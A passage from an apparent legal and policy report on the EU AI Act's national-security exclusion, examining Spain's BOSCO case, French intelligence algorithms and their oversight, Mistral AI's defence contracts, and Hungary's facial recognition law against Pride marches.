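In favour of disclosure, the Supreme Court noted that BOSCO decided about poor people's rights automatically and without giving reasons. Public access was more important, it added, because no independent authority was checking whether such applications worked properly. Once Spain has an effective supervisor for such systems, a ministry could argue that the public no longer needs to see the code. On intellectual property, the judges found that the state had less to protect than a private company, because it had written the program for a public task and was not competing in a market. They suggested that the ministry could limit the remaining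 risk by making Civio sign a confidentiality undertaking.

Prabu and Wisniak see BOSCO as a sign of how governments might abuse Article 2(3). The case shows that a ministry will invoke national security even over a discount on electricity bills, with very little explanation. It is weaker evidence of how a court would treat the AI Act, because the Spanish judges applied a transparency law with an express proportionality test, which Article 2(3) lacks. BOSCO may not be an AI system under the Act, since it seems to apply fixed rules that people wrote. Judges would probably also be more cautious about software that tracks suspected terrorists.

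Prabu and Wisniak also describe a case from Serbia, which is not an EU member. The country's equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm behind a 2021 law on social benefits, and the government refused on national-security grounds. Even a public authority can therefore be refused access. Civio, a private group, had a court that was willing to examine the refusal it received.

### What lawsuits can give a monitor

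Prabu and Wisniak recommend strategic litigation, in which a group chooses a case partly for its effect on later ones. Such litigation can take years, as in the BOSCO case, which Civio won almost exactly seven years after requesting information. The judgment concerned the source code of a single application, but as a result Spanish authorities now have to weigh the public interest before refusing any such request. The transparency council had already changed its approach to algorithms by 2024, and it withdrew from the appeal instead of defending its earlier decision.

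People can also challenge a measure in court only if they know it exists. BOSCO appeared in published regulations. SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland knew about their duties because the law imposed them openly, and Privacy International could act only after the British programme became public. Prabu and Wisniak therefore advise campaigners to work with investigative journalists, who can look for the companies, data and authorities behind a secret system before anyone goes to court.

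Article 2(3) also removes companies as likely claimants. The German companies went to court because the state had imposed a burden on them. A company that sells face-matching software to an intelligence service has fewer duties because of the exclusion, so it has no reason to challenge it. The people whose faces are compared do have a reason, but they may never learn that the software was used on them.

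A case could still arise in several ways. A defendant might challenge evidence that an intelligence service passed to the police. A market surveillance authority might fine a company that claimed to be exempt. The Commission could also sue a member state that used national security as a pretext. In the first two situations, the national court could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 2(3), or whether it is valid. The Commission receives a copy of every such request and can comment on it, so it would learn about a disputed system even if nobody had reported it to the AI Office. The Court typically takes more than a year to answer.

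There is little to litigate so far, because the detailed rules for high-risk systems in policing and border control do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a dispute over the exclusion would most likely concern one of the Act's bans, such as the one on live face recognition. When Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024, no case on the exclusion, Article 2(3), had reached the Court of Justice. In February 2026, Prabu and Wisniak called on campaigners to bring such a case and mentioned no existing ones.

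## French intelligence algorithms and the bodies that oversee them

Since 2017 the French government has run programs that search phone and internet records for signs of a threat to national security. Only six intelligence services may request these programs, so they are among the clearest examples of what Article 2(3) excludes from the AI Act. France's Intelligence Act of July 2015 first permitted the technique, which French officials call "the algorithm", as an experiment. When the government asked Parliament to expand it, Jourda (2026), in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, explained to the Senate in detail how it works.

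### From a pattern to a name

The algorithms look for people who fit a pattern of behaviour drawn from the intelligence services' experience and whom the services do not yet know, whereas most surveillance begins with a suspect. They search connection data, the same kind of phone and internet records as in the data-retention cases. The patterns are secret, but one might, for instance, pick out phones that contact a number on a watch list and then go silent.

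An intelligence service that wants an algorithm designs it with the *groupement interministériel de contrôle* (GIC), an office under the prime minister that carries out surveillance on the services' behalf. The design takes about eighteen months. The CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees French surveillance, then gives an opinion, and the prime minister decides whether to authorise the algorithm. The first authorisation lasts two months and each renewal lasts four.

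The operators' data go to the GIC, which alone may run the algorithm and must immediately destroy everything that does not match the pattern. The government had first planned to put probes directly on the operators' networks. According to a text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, the CNCTR considers handling the data centrally at the GIC an essential safeguard because it keeps the intelligence services away from the data.

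To learn who triggered an alert, the service needs a second authorisation from the prime minister or a delegate, after another opinion from the CNCTR. Each alert requires its own authorisation. If it is granted, the GIC identifies the person and collects the related data, which the service has 60 days to use before they must be destroyed. A badly designed algorithm that flagged thousands of people would therefore not, on its own, allow the service to open files on them all. But Jourda notes that a service may still get some of the same connection data through a different surveillance technique.

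The CNCTR concludes that the technique is not mass surveillance, because it does not show the intelligence services what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. That fairly describes what an analyst sees, but the program examines the records of everyone whose data pass through it, and people who know this may become more careful about whom they call.

The GIC has put eight algorithms into service since 2017, and six were still running in 2026. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) also reported six in June, when the government sent a report on the algorithms' use against terrorism to the heads of four parliamentary committees. Jourda gives no count of authorisations, alerts or identifications. Six algorithms in continuous use would need about eighteen renewals a year, but that number is a poor measure of their reach, since one algorithm can search the records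 of millions of people. The number of identifications would be much more useful to a monitor.

### How lawmakers widened the technique

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Experiment begins in law, for preventing terrorism only |
| July 2021 | Technique becomes permanent and may use full web addresses |
| July 2024 | Foreign interference and national defence added until July 2028 |
| June 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes down the use of web addresses and a planned extension to organised crime |
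| August 2026 | Web addresses return and organised crime is added; every purpose except terrorism expires on 1 July 2029 |

Web addresses were the most contentious data because they can reveal what someone reads as well as whom they contact. The address of a search page, for example, often contains the words the person typed. In 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, examined a drug-trafficking law that would have let the algorithms look for organised crime. La Quadrature du Net (2025) and others argued that this was unconstitutional. The council agreed. It also struck down the intelligence services' existing permission to use web addresses, which they had held for nearly four years and which the council had never reviewed.

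Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026 that the French algorithms had expanded to cover websites and web searches. The services then had no legal power to use full web addresses in the algorithms, but they regained it six months later. The new text, in the Journal officiel (2026), allows the use of an address only if it leads to material connected with a threat, if there are serious reasons to think that people use the page for a threat, or if its technical features could reveal one. Critics quoted by the Assemblée nationale objected that the second condition invites a very broad reading. The objection is reasonable, since a popular messaging site or video platform could meet that condition.

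More than 60 left-wing and overseas deputies challenged parts of the 2026 law. The Constitutional Council rejected their challenge on 6 August and also approved wider powers of digital surveillance, according to Social Mag's *LPM : le Conseil constitutionnel valide les dérogations écologiques sans filet*.

In Parliament, Molac, Bataille and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Amendement N°364* to delete the extension because it came "sans aucune évaluation" (without any evaluation), but they never moved the amendment. Their complaint was slightly overstated, since the government had reported to Parliament on the technique in 2020, and parliamentarians who oversee the services said in May 2026 that some algorithms had not produced the expected results. Those parliamentarians thought it too early to draw conclusions, but lawmakers then added a new purpose.

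The most important limit for political power is that lawmakers have never allowed the services to use the algorithms to prevent collective violence that seriously disturbs public peace. Of the purposes for which French law permits surveillance, this is the closest to the policing of protest. "Foreign interference" is a more flexible term, and a government could try to apply it to an opposition movement with allies abroad, though it would first have to clear the pattern with the CNCTR.

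### Why the AI Office would learn almost nothing

The AI Act gives the AI Office no way to ask about these algorithms. An intelligence service requests them, a government office runs them, and their original purposes fall within national security. The Act does not require anyone to document or register them, or to report incidents to Brussels. They also seem to contain no general-purpose model, so the Office has no model developer to question.

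The algorithms may not be AI as the Act defines it. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, whereas Jourda describes a tool that cross-checks data by following a finite series of instructions. Prabu and Wisniak, however, present the programs as AI. Officials who want to reassure the public have a reason to stress how simple the programs are, and a program that learned its patterns from past cases would probably meet the definition. Because the design is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the programs meet it.

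Extending the algorithms to organised crime makes it less certain that the exclusion covers them. Under the Court of Justice's rulings, even serious crime is not a matter of national security, so an algorithm that looked only for drug traffickers would seem to come under the Act, provided it counted as AI. From December 2027 it might also be a high-risk system, since the list for law enforcement includes profiling people to detect crimes. The French government could reply that its intelligence services are not law-enforcement authorities, or that the largest trafficking networks threaten the state. If those arguments failed, a French authority would supervise the algorithm, and the Commission would see at most an entry in the closed part of the EU's database.

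Other EU law does apply to the algorithms. In its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's connection data on much the same conditions as it set for general data retention, and it also required a person to re-examine each match. But a national court would have to enforce those conditions, and they give the AI Office no right to information.

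### Who does watch

The CNCTR has nine members: four parliamentarians, four senior judges and an expert in electronic communications. A secretariat of around twenty people, some with technical training, supports them. The commission has unusually good access to the algorithms. It takes part in their design, although no law requires this, and discusses the settings with the GIC and the service before it gives its formal opinion. Since August 2026 it has had permanent, complete and direct access to the data the algorithms search and to their alerts. The GIC must tell it about every change.

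The CNCTR advises the prime minister, who decides whether to authorise an algorithm. If the prime minister authorises one against the commission's advice, the case goes immediately to the Conseil d'État, and the GIC may not start the algorithm until the judges have ruled. The same now applies if the commission does not give its opinion on a new algorithm within 30 days, or 45 if the algorithm uses web addresses. The government cannot bypass this review by claiming urgency.

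Renewals have weaker protection. The CNCTR has seven days to respond. If it doesn't, the general rules treat it as having given an opinion, and the prime minister can go ahead. This could become a weakness if the workload grows. The CNCTR's president told Jourda that the commission already considered itself at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse.

The CNCTR's workload has also grown for other surveillance techniques. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), the parliamentary intelligence committee, reported that in 2024 the CNCTR gave 5,715 opinions on requests to collect data from people's computers and phones, up from 2,418 in 2020. It gave another 14,316 on phone tapping. Data from hacked devices are also harder to inspect than the algorithms, because they are not all in one place. At the CNCTR's request, the services are building a central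 store, which should be ready by the end of 2027, according to Intelligence Online's *French wiretap watchdog keeps close eye on services' 'hacking'* (2026).

The CNCTR depends on the services it oversees for some of its tools. Intelligence Online's *Surveillance des communications internationales* (2026) reported that the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, had equipped the commission to monitor the surveillance of international communications. This is probably better than having no tools, but a service that builds the tools used to inspect it knows what the inspectors can see. The law also denies the commission access to information supplied by foreign services. If an allied service ran its own AI system and sent French intelligence a list of suspects, the commission could not ask to see the list.

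Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can ask the CNCTR to check and can then complain to the Conseil d'État, where a special panel of judges may read secret files that the complainant may not see. If the judges find nothing unlawful, their ruling does not reveal whether any surveillance took place. If they find a breach, they can cancel the authorisation and order the intelligence service to destroy the data, but they tell the complainant only that the breach occurred. If an algorithm scanned and discarded someone's records, the judges could confirm little of that person's complaint.

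The parliamentary committee has four deputies and four senators and works under secrecy rules. It can question ministers and the heads of the services, and it looks at intelligence policy more than at individual operations. A group of Green deputies persuaded the Assembly that the committee should receive a fuller version of the government's reports on the new purposes (Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026, *Amendement N° CL25*). The final law requires that version to present the algorithms in use. The law's deadline for the first report, 1 July 2026, was copied from the 2024 law, and that date had already passed when the new law appeared in August. The next report is due by January 2029.

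The public can read the CNCTR's annual report and whatever the parliamentary committee decides to publish. These explain the procedure well but not what the algorithms have found. The 2026 law also makes it riskier for insiders to disclose that information. Employees of the six services, and people who left within the past ten years, must now show the minister any book or other work about the services before publishing it. The minister can block passages that would expose secrets or working methods, and an author who ignores this faces up to a year in prison.

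The CNCTR can inspect the algorithms' settings and data directly, which the AI Office cannot do with any state system. But it checks whether surveillance is lawful, not whether a government is accumulating power. Because each country designs its own oversight, the CNCTR also does not help people in countries that lack a similarly equipped body.

### What the Strasbourg court requires

The European Convention on Human Rights applies to national security. Under Article 8, a state may interfere with private life to protect national security only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society. In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights explained how these conditions apply to bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch*, against the United Kingdom, and *Centrum för rättvisa*, against Sweden.

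The court accepted that states may collect communications in bulk, provided that a body independent of the government authorises the operation at the outset, an independent supervisor follows it, and an independent review takes place afterwards. National law must also set out the grounds for interception, how the services choose and examine material, and when they must erase it. Connection data need protection too, since the court was not persuaded that collecting them is necessarily less intrusive than collecting the content of messages.

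Britain lost partly because a minister had authorised the interception. In Sweden a court authorised interception, but the country lost because of gaps in its rules on erasing material, sharing it with foreign services and reviewing complaints. France does reasonably well on authorisation, since the Conseil d'État can stop a new algorithm that the CNCTR opposes. Its complaints procedure is more doubtful, because a person whose complaint fails learns almost nothing.

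The Strasbourg court has not settled the matter. French journalists and lawyers challenged the 2015 law there, but the court declined to hear the case because they had not first used the French complaints procedure. Such cases are also slow. The British case began in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American and British surveillance, and took almost eight years. The court can tell a state that its safeguards are inadequate, but it has no inspectors to check what an algorithm is currently set to detect.

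The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI adds little here. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international human-rights law and democratic institutions. France already has those human-rights duties. The EU signed the treaty in September 2024 and plans to implement it through the AI Act and other existing EU law, which would leave the Act's national-security exclusion unchanged. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and it had fewer than five at the end of 2025.

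### The Olympic cameras

The French government used AI to analyze camera footage for the 2024 Paris Olympics. It justified this as a public-security measure and made no national-security claim, so the exclusion in Article 2(3) did not apply. Prabu and Wisniak name Wintics, Videtics, Orange Business and ChapsVision as suppliers of the software, which watched crowds for "abnormal behavior". A May 2023 law permitted the experiment but prohibited face recognition. Maggiore and colleagues note that the Constitutional Council approved the plan that month, and that Amnesty International called it a serious threat to civic freedoms. An August 2023 government decree listed eight kinds of event that the software could look for, including an abandoned bag, a fire, a person on the ground and a sudden crowd movement.

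Prabu and Wisniak, whose organisation campaigned against the cameras, argue that the AI Act prohibits them. This is hard to reconcile with the text, because the ban on live remote biometric identification concerns software that works out who someone is, and a program that measures crowd density does not identify anyone. For the same reason, the cameras might not count as high-risk. The question had little practical effect, since the Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and the experiment ended on 31 March.

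Most of what the public knows about the cameras comes from disclosures that French law required. The decree listed in advance the events the software could be used to detect, and the law required an evaluation, which the government received in early 2025. The evaluators found that the software was fairly good at detecting people who had entered a closed area but unreliable with abandoned objects and fires. No comparable test of the intelligence algorithms has been published, although an error by those algorithms could put someone under surveillance.

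Lawmakers tried to extend the experiment to 2027 in a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck the extension down because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then proposed, in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, to restart the cameras and run them until the end of 2027.

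## General-purpose models supplied to armed forces and intelligence services

The French armed forces ministry buys language models from Mistral AI, a Paris company that also has civilian customers and is subject to the AI Office's strongest powers. The exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems" and does not mention general-purpose models. On a literal reading, the Office could question Mistral about a model that an army relies on, but could not question the army. The Office has no model developer to question about the French government's intelligence algorithms and crowd cameras.

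### What the French armed forces bought

The French defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a cooperation protocol with Mistral in March 2025. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the two would research robotics, automation, models that run inside equipment and models that handle more than text, and would turn some of the results into products for the armed forces. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) repeats both aims.

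A framework agreement between Mistral AI and France's armed forces ministry followed on 16 December 2025. It runs for three years and its value is secret, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The ministry announced the deal in January 2026. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reported that the agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's "services" seem to include its intelligence services, such as the DGSE, but the press accounts don't name them. Mistral said that its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models (train existing models further for a special purpose) on defence data.

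The official statements give little detail about uses beyond "operational needs". The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, citing the French magazine L'Usine Nouvelle, lists possible uses as transcription, translation, document analysis and improving the ministry's own models. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's technical deputy director, adds drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions. It mentions Pendragon, a military robotics unit, once as part of the partnership and once as a project alongside it, so Mistral's role there is unclear. Army Recognition inferred a longer list, which includes working through captured documents, from Mistral's product range.

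Translation has little effect on who holds power. Planning and robotics matter more, because they could reduce the number of officers and soldiers whose cooperation a government needs. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how much of the agreement serves each purpose.

### Whether the exclusion covers models

The argument that Mistral keeps its duties begins with Article 2(1), which in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models separately. Article 2(3), the national-security exclusion, covers only systems. By contrast, the exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release both cover "AI systems or AI models". The Council's 2022 draft of those two exemptions had covered only systems, so negotiators added models there but not to the national-security exclusion. That makes it less likely, though still possible,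 that they left models out of the exclusion by mistake. Modulos, a company that sells software for complying with AI rules, also tells its customers that the model rules still bind the provider when the use is classified.

The contrary reading relies on the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), which says that "this Regulation", and therefore its rules on models, may not affect member states' competences concerning national security. If the Office restricted a model that an army used to plan operations, France could argue that this affected its national security, whatever the Act calls the product. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this argument because it justifies the military exclusion partly by the treaty article that reserves national security to the member states. It would also be odd to exempt a command system but regulate the model that is its most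 important component.

However, the clause protects the powers of states, and a duty to document a model that anyone can buy hardly limits a state's power to run its army. The Court of Justice has also refused to put a measure outside EU law merely because it serves national security. The clause is a better defence against specific demands, such as a request for the questions that officers typed into a model or an order that would disable a system during an operation. The most defensible position is probably that the provider's ordinary duties continue and the state can object to particular demands.

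Even if "AI systems" included models, Mistral's commercial models would still fall under the Act because they do not serve "exclusively" military purposes. Civilian ministries, for example, are trying out Mistral Medium in a joint experiment under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Whether "AI systems" includes models therefore matters most for versions that only the armed forces receive.

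### A commercial model used through an interface

If a ministry uses a commercial model through an API, as any business customer would, the provider keeps its duties and the AI Office continues to supervise it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways to place a model on the market, including first offering it in the EU through an API, as a download, through a cloud service or as a copy on a customer's own servers. The list contains no exception for military customers, and the model will normally be on the market before the ministry signs up.

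The ministry's own tool is an AI system, so the Act treats it differently. If officers use it only to plan operations, the Act does not apply. But the ministry also uses AI for human resources, health, finance and infrastructure, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. A tool that ranks applicants for civilian office jobs would be hard to describe as serving exclusively defence purposes, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A French authority would normally supervise such a tool. But if Mistral had built the tool on its own model and supplied it to the ministry, the AI Office would supervise Mistral as the tool's provider.

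This arrangement gives the developer the most information, because every question passes through its computers or those of its cloud company. The developer can at least see how heavily the ministry uses the model. But it may have agreed not to keep the questions, and a military customer has good reason to insist on that. Armed forces are also unlikely to send their most sensitive material to an outside company's computers, so the Office would learn least about the most important uses.

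### An adapted version on the ministry's own servers

The French agreement provides for models fine-tuned on defence data and running on French infrastructure. The Act's treatment of these models depends on who fine-tunes them.

If Mistral itself trains a version of its model for the French army, the Commission regards the result as the same model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout and, if the model carries systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. Read literally, these rules would require Mistral to document how it trained the army's version and on what kind of data, and to show this to the Office on request. Mistral might even have to mention defence data in its published summary of training content. Lawmakers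 are very unlikely to have wanted this, which is a good argument for the contrary reading in this situation.

If the ministry's engineers do the fine-tuning, the Commission's test is how much computing power it takes. The Commission normally treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so the threshold would be about 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens of military documents would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

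If the ministry neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power Mistral used, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The example is well below both, so the ministry would not become a provider, and Mistral would have no duty to document somebody else's changes.

The two cases may be hard to tell apart. Mistral's engineers could fine-tune a model on the ministry's computers under AMIAD's direction. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the model's weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. A ministry that holds the weights could therefore claim the adaptation as its own work, and Mistral's documentation would then not cover the military version.

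A ministry can also use a model without involving the developer. In February 2025 the Ministère des Armées (2025) announced GenIAl.intradef, an AI platform for all its civilian and military staff. It runs on the ministry's own infrastructure with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and had passed 100,000 users by the end of that year, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. The developer of a downloaded model may not know that an army uses it. If the model has a genuinely free licence and no systemic risk, its developer does not have to keep technical documentation for the Office.

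### A model the state trains for itself

A developer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Under these definitions, an army that trains a model and keeps it for its own use would have no duties as a model provider, even if Article 2(3) did not exist.

Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, even for the provider's own use. The recital's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu makes an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat internal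 use that affects people's rights as a form of placing on the market.

Suppose an interior ministry trained its own language model and built a search tool for detectives on it. Because the tool would affect the rights of people in the case files, a recital in the AI Act might make the ministry the provider of a general-purpose model. The AI Office could then demand documents from the ministry and evaluate its model. The government would argue that a recital cannot override the Act's definitions, which require commercial activity, and it might well win. But this is one of the few ways the Office's powers over models could apply directly to a government.

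The argument is much weaker for an army or an intelligence service. The Act does not apply to a system that such a body puts into service exclusively for defence or national security, so putting the system into service could hardly make the Act's rules apply to the model it contains. The clause on national competences also applies most strongly when a state builds and uses a security tool without any outside company.

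France has some of the equipment it would need to build its own model. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced what it called Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI. L'Usine Nouvelle mentions the ministry's "own models", which suggests that the ministry has already trained or adapted some, though they may be narrow. The loyalty to one leader that Davidson and colleagues describe would also be easier to hide in a state-built model, because the AI Act would give no outside evaluator a right to examine it.

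### What a provider would have to tell the AI Office

The Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to send the Office a list of their customers. Other information could still reveal military use, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes most of that information.

| Information | When the Office gets it | What it could reveal about a military customer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model with systemic risk | Within two weeks, often before training ends | Very little, since it mainly concerns computing power |
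| Technical documentation | On request | The kind of data behind a military version, if the provider made that version |
| Acceptable-use policy | On request, with the documentation | Whether the provider allows military or surveillance uses |
| Report of a serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | The customer, if the incident happened in its system |
| Reply to a request for information | By the deadline in the request | Customers and safeguards, if the Office can justify asking about them |

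Public accounts of the Office's August 2026 requests mention no question about military customers, and Mistral is not among the recipients Virkkunen has named. Answers to two of the questions could still reveal information about such customers. A complete answer about protection against theft would have to mention copies of a model on customers' servers. A developer answering truthfully about monitoring use after release might have to say that it cannot monitor a copy on a closed military network.

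### How secrecy could block an answer

If the Office asked Mistral about safeguards on the ministry's version, the answer might contain classified information. Under French law, people who disclose defence secrets entrusted to them face up to seven years in prison, so Mistral would need the ministry's permission to reply. If the ministry refused, employees who answered anyway would risk prosecution, but the Commission could fine the company for not answering.

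The French government could also rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. The state has wide but not unlimited discretion. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled against several states that had refused to pay customs duties on imported military equipment. The states had argued, among other things, that the customs procedure could reveal details of their purchases. The Court held that a state must prove that it needs the exemption, and pointed out that customs officials can be bound to confidentiality.

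Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential and expressly mentions national-security interests and classified information. The Commission also has staff with security clearance. So secrecy need not prevent an answer, but a government could probably delay one for years if it wanted to. In the meantime, the public might not know that the Office had asked.

France has since given defence AI a status that could strengthen its position in a dispute with the Office. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) announced in June that defence AI was now an "essential security interest", a phrase very close to the wording of Article 346. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said this put AI on the same level as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The stated aim was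 to buy AI faster, in weeks instead of months where necessary, and the announcement does not mention the AI Act. The designation would be more useful for weapons than for office software, because the ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force.

### The defence side's objection

Some defence specialists think that civilian rules already reach too far into military procurement. Cheverton (2025) argues in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, that exemptions cannot fully protect armed forces that depend on the same technology as civilians. If rules on general-purpose models lead a developer to delay a release or remove a capability, its military customers could be affected too. Restrictions on police AI could make tools for counterterrorism and covert surveillance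 more expensive, because fewer customers would share the cost. Even a register that left out military tools could help an enemy if it listed the commercial models those tools are built on.

Vogiatzoglou points to a similar complication with public funding, since AI systems developed under EU security-research programmes, in which she includes the European Defence Fund, must comply with EU law. That requirement does not by itself bring a purely military system under the AI Act, but developers have to work out which rules apply.

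Cheverton mostly describes effects that might occur, and PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored her paper. The French agreement gives her argument little support so far. Mistral and the ministry signed it more than four months after the rules for new general-purpose models began to apply. The ministry complained about slow purchasing in June 2026, but it blamed ordinary public-procurement procedures. However, this is only one agreement, and the Office could not enforce the model rules until August 2026, so the effects she describes may still occur.

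Some of the rules also help military buyers. A provider must tell developers who build on its model what the model can and cannot do, and a defence ministry building its own tools needs the same information. Cheverton herself recommends that defence standards follow civilian ones as far as possible and that armed forces adopt civilian safety tools to save money.

Her concern is most convincing for withdrawal orders. If the Office ordered a provider to withdraw a model, military staff who used it through an API would lose access along with everyone else. A copy on the ministry's own servers could keep running, though the provider might have to stop updating it. The risk of such an order therefore gives armed forces a reason to keep their own copies, which also leaves the developer with less information to give the Office.

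## Hungary's facial recognition law and the Budapest Pride march

In March 2025 the Hungarian government changed the law to let the police use facial recognition on people who attended banned demonstrations. The AI Act covers this kind of police work, and its ban on live facial recognition in public places had taken effect six weeks earlier. The AI Office could not use its powers over model developers against face-matching software. Enforcement depended on Hungarian authorities and courts, and on the Commission's power to sue a member state.

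### A law against attending

In February 2025 Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, told the organisers of Budapest Pride "not to bother preparing for this year's parade". On 18 March parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. The changes took effect on 15 April, according to *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition*, a legal analysis by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

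The amendments banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality or gender change to minors. Attending one became a petty offence, with a fine of up to about €500. The police could already use facial recognition for petty offences that carried a prison sentence, and the amendments extended this to every petty offence, including jaywalking.

Other rules made it hard to avoid identification or the fine. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) described them to a United Nations expert in their *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur*. Anyone who covers their face at a demonstration or organises a banned one risks up to a year in prison. The state can collect an unpaid fine as a tax after 30 days, even while an appeal is pending.

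The police compare faces with a national register of biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces. The templates come from photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, and from criminal and asylum records, so the register includes most Hungarians. In the standard procedure, two experts at the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences must independently agree on a match. For petty offences and identity checks, the police can use an automatic comparison instead. They submit a still image, the system returns codes for the five closest faces, and the police decide which one may be their suspect.

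### What the police are known to have done

The city of Budapest declared the march a municipal event to get around the ban, but the police prohibited it. More than 200,000 people marched on 28 June 2025, according to blue News' *Record Pride in Budapest could be followed by record penalties* (2025). The authorities then announced they would not open petty-offence proceedings against participants.

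The police were stricter in Pécs, the only other Hungarian city with an annual Pride march. They banned the march planned for 4 October, and the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, upheld the ban. The organiser held the march anyway, and the police questioned him as a criminal suspect. By early November, they had recommended that prosecutors charge him.

It is unclear whether the police ran marchers' faces through the system. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people saw facial recognition vans at both marches. Prabu and Wisniak, who work for ECNL, write that Hungary deployed the technology against protesters. Neither account cites a police statement or a person whom the software identified, and a van with cameras can record a crowd without matching anyone's face. Hungarian law also requires the police to open proceedings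 before they request a comparison for a petty offence, and they opened none against participants in the Budapest march. They could still have used facial recognition for identity checks or to investigate the organisers. Before the march, experts quoted by Euronews (2025) doubted that the state had the technical resources to monitor the event.

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union sought more information through freedom-of-information requests between March and July 2025. The forensic institute (NSZKK, its Hungarian initials) gave the fullest figures. NSZKK (2025) reported 28,418 requests for facial analysis in 2024, about twice as many as in 2020, and agreements with 219 bodies entitled to make such requests. These figures cover every kind of case, so they don't show how many requests related to protests.

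The institute added that it did not perform automatic comparisons and used the software only as a client. EDRi's lawyers had believed the police connected to the institute's own system. By November the three Hungarian groups had identified the Ministry of Energy as the operator. The authorities refused to disclose the software's brand, accuracy or speed, and police bodies said they collected no figures on wrongful identifications.

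### After the 2026 election

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority. The same month, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law on which the Pride ban was based violated EU law, according to Modern Ghana's *LGBTQ rights in Hungary*. In early June prosecutors dropped the charges against Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and the organisers of the 2025 march. Eszter Polgári of Háttér Society told The Insider that this decision followed directly from the Court's ruling. The police approved the next march.

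The facial recognition rules lasted longer. In September, Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) quoted Máté Szabó, professional director of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, as saying the new government had not yet changed them. He wanted parliament to repeal them as quickly as it had passed them. He also warned against judging a surveillance power by how people expect a popular government to use it.

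On 13 October parliament repealed the 2021 provisions, by 139 votes to 59 according to Respekt's *Maďarský parlament zrušil Orbánova ustanovení namířená proti LGBT+*. TGCOM24's *L'Ungheria elimina la prima legge anti- Lgbtqia+ voluta da Orbán* reports that the new government also removed the ban on attending LGBT-themed demonstrations. Neither report mentions the extension of facial recognition to all petty offences. If that extension is still in force, the police could use facial recognition on people at a demonstration banned for some other reason.

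### What Article 5(1)(h) forbids

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. It allows three exceptions, and only where the use is strictly necessary:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
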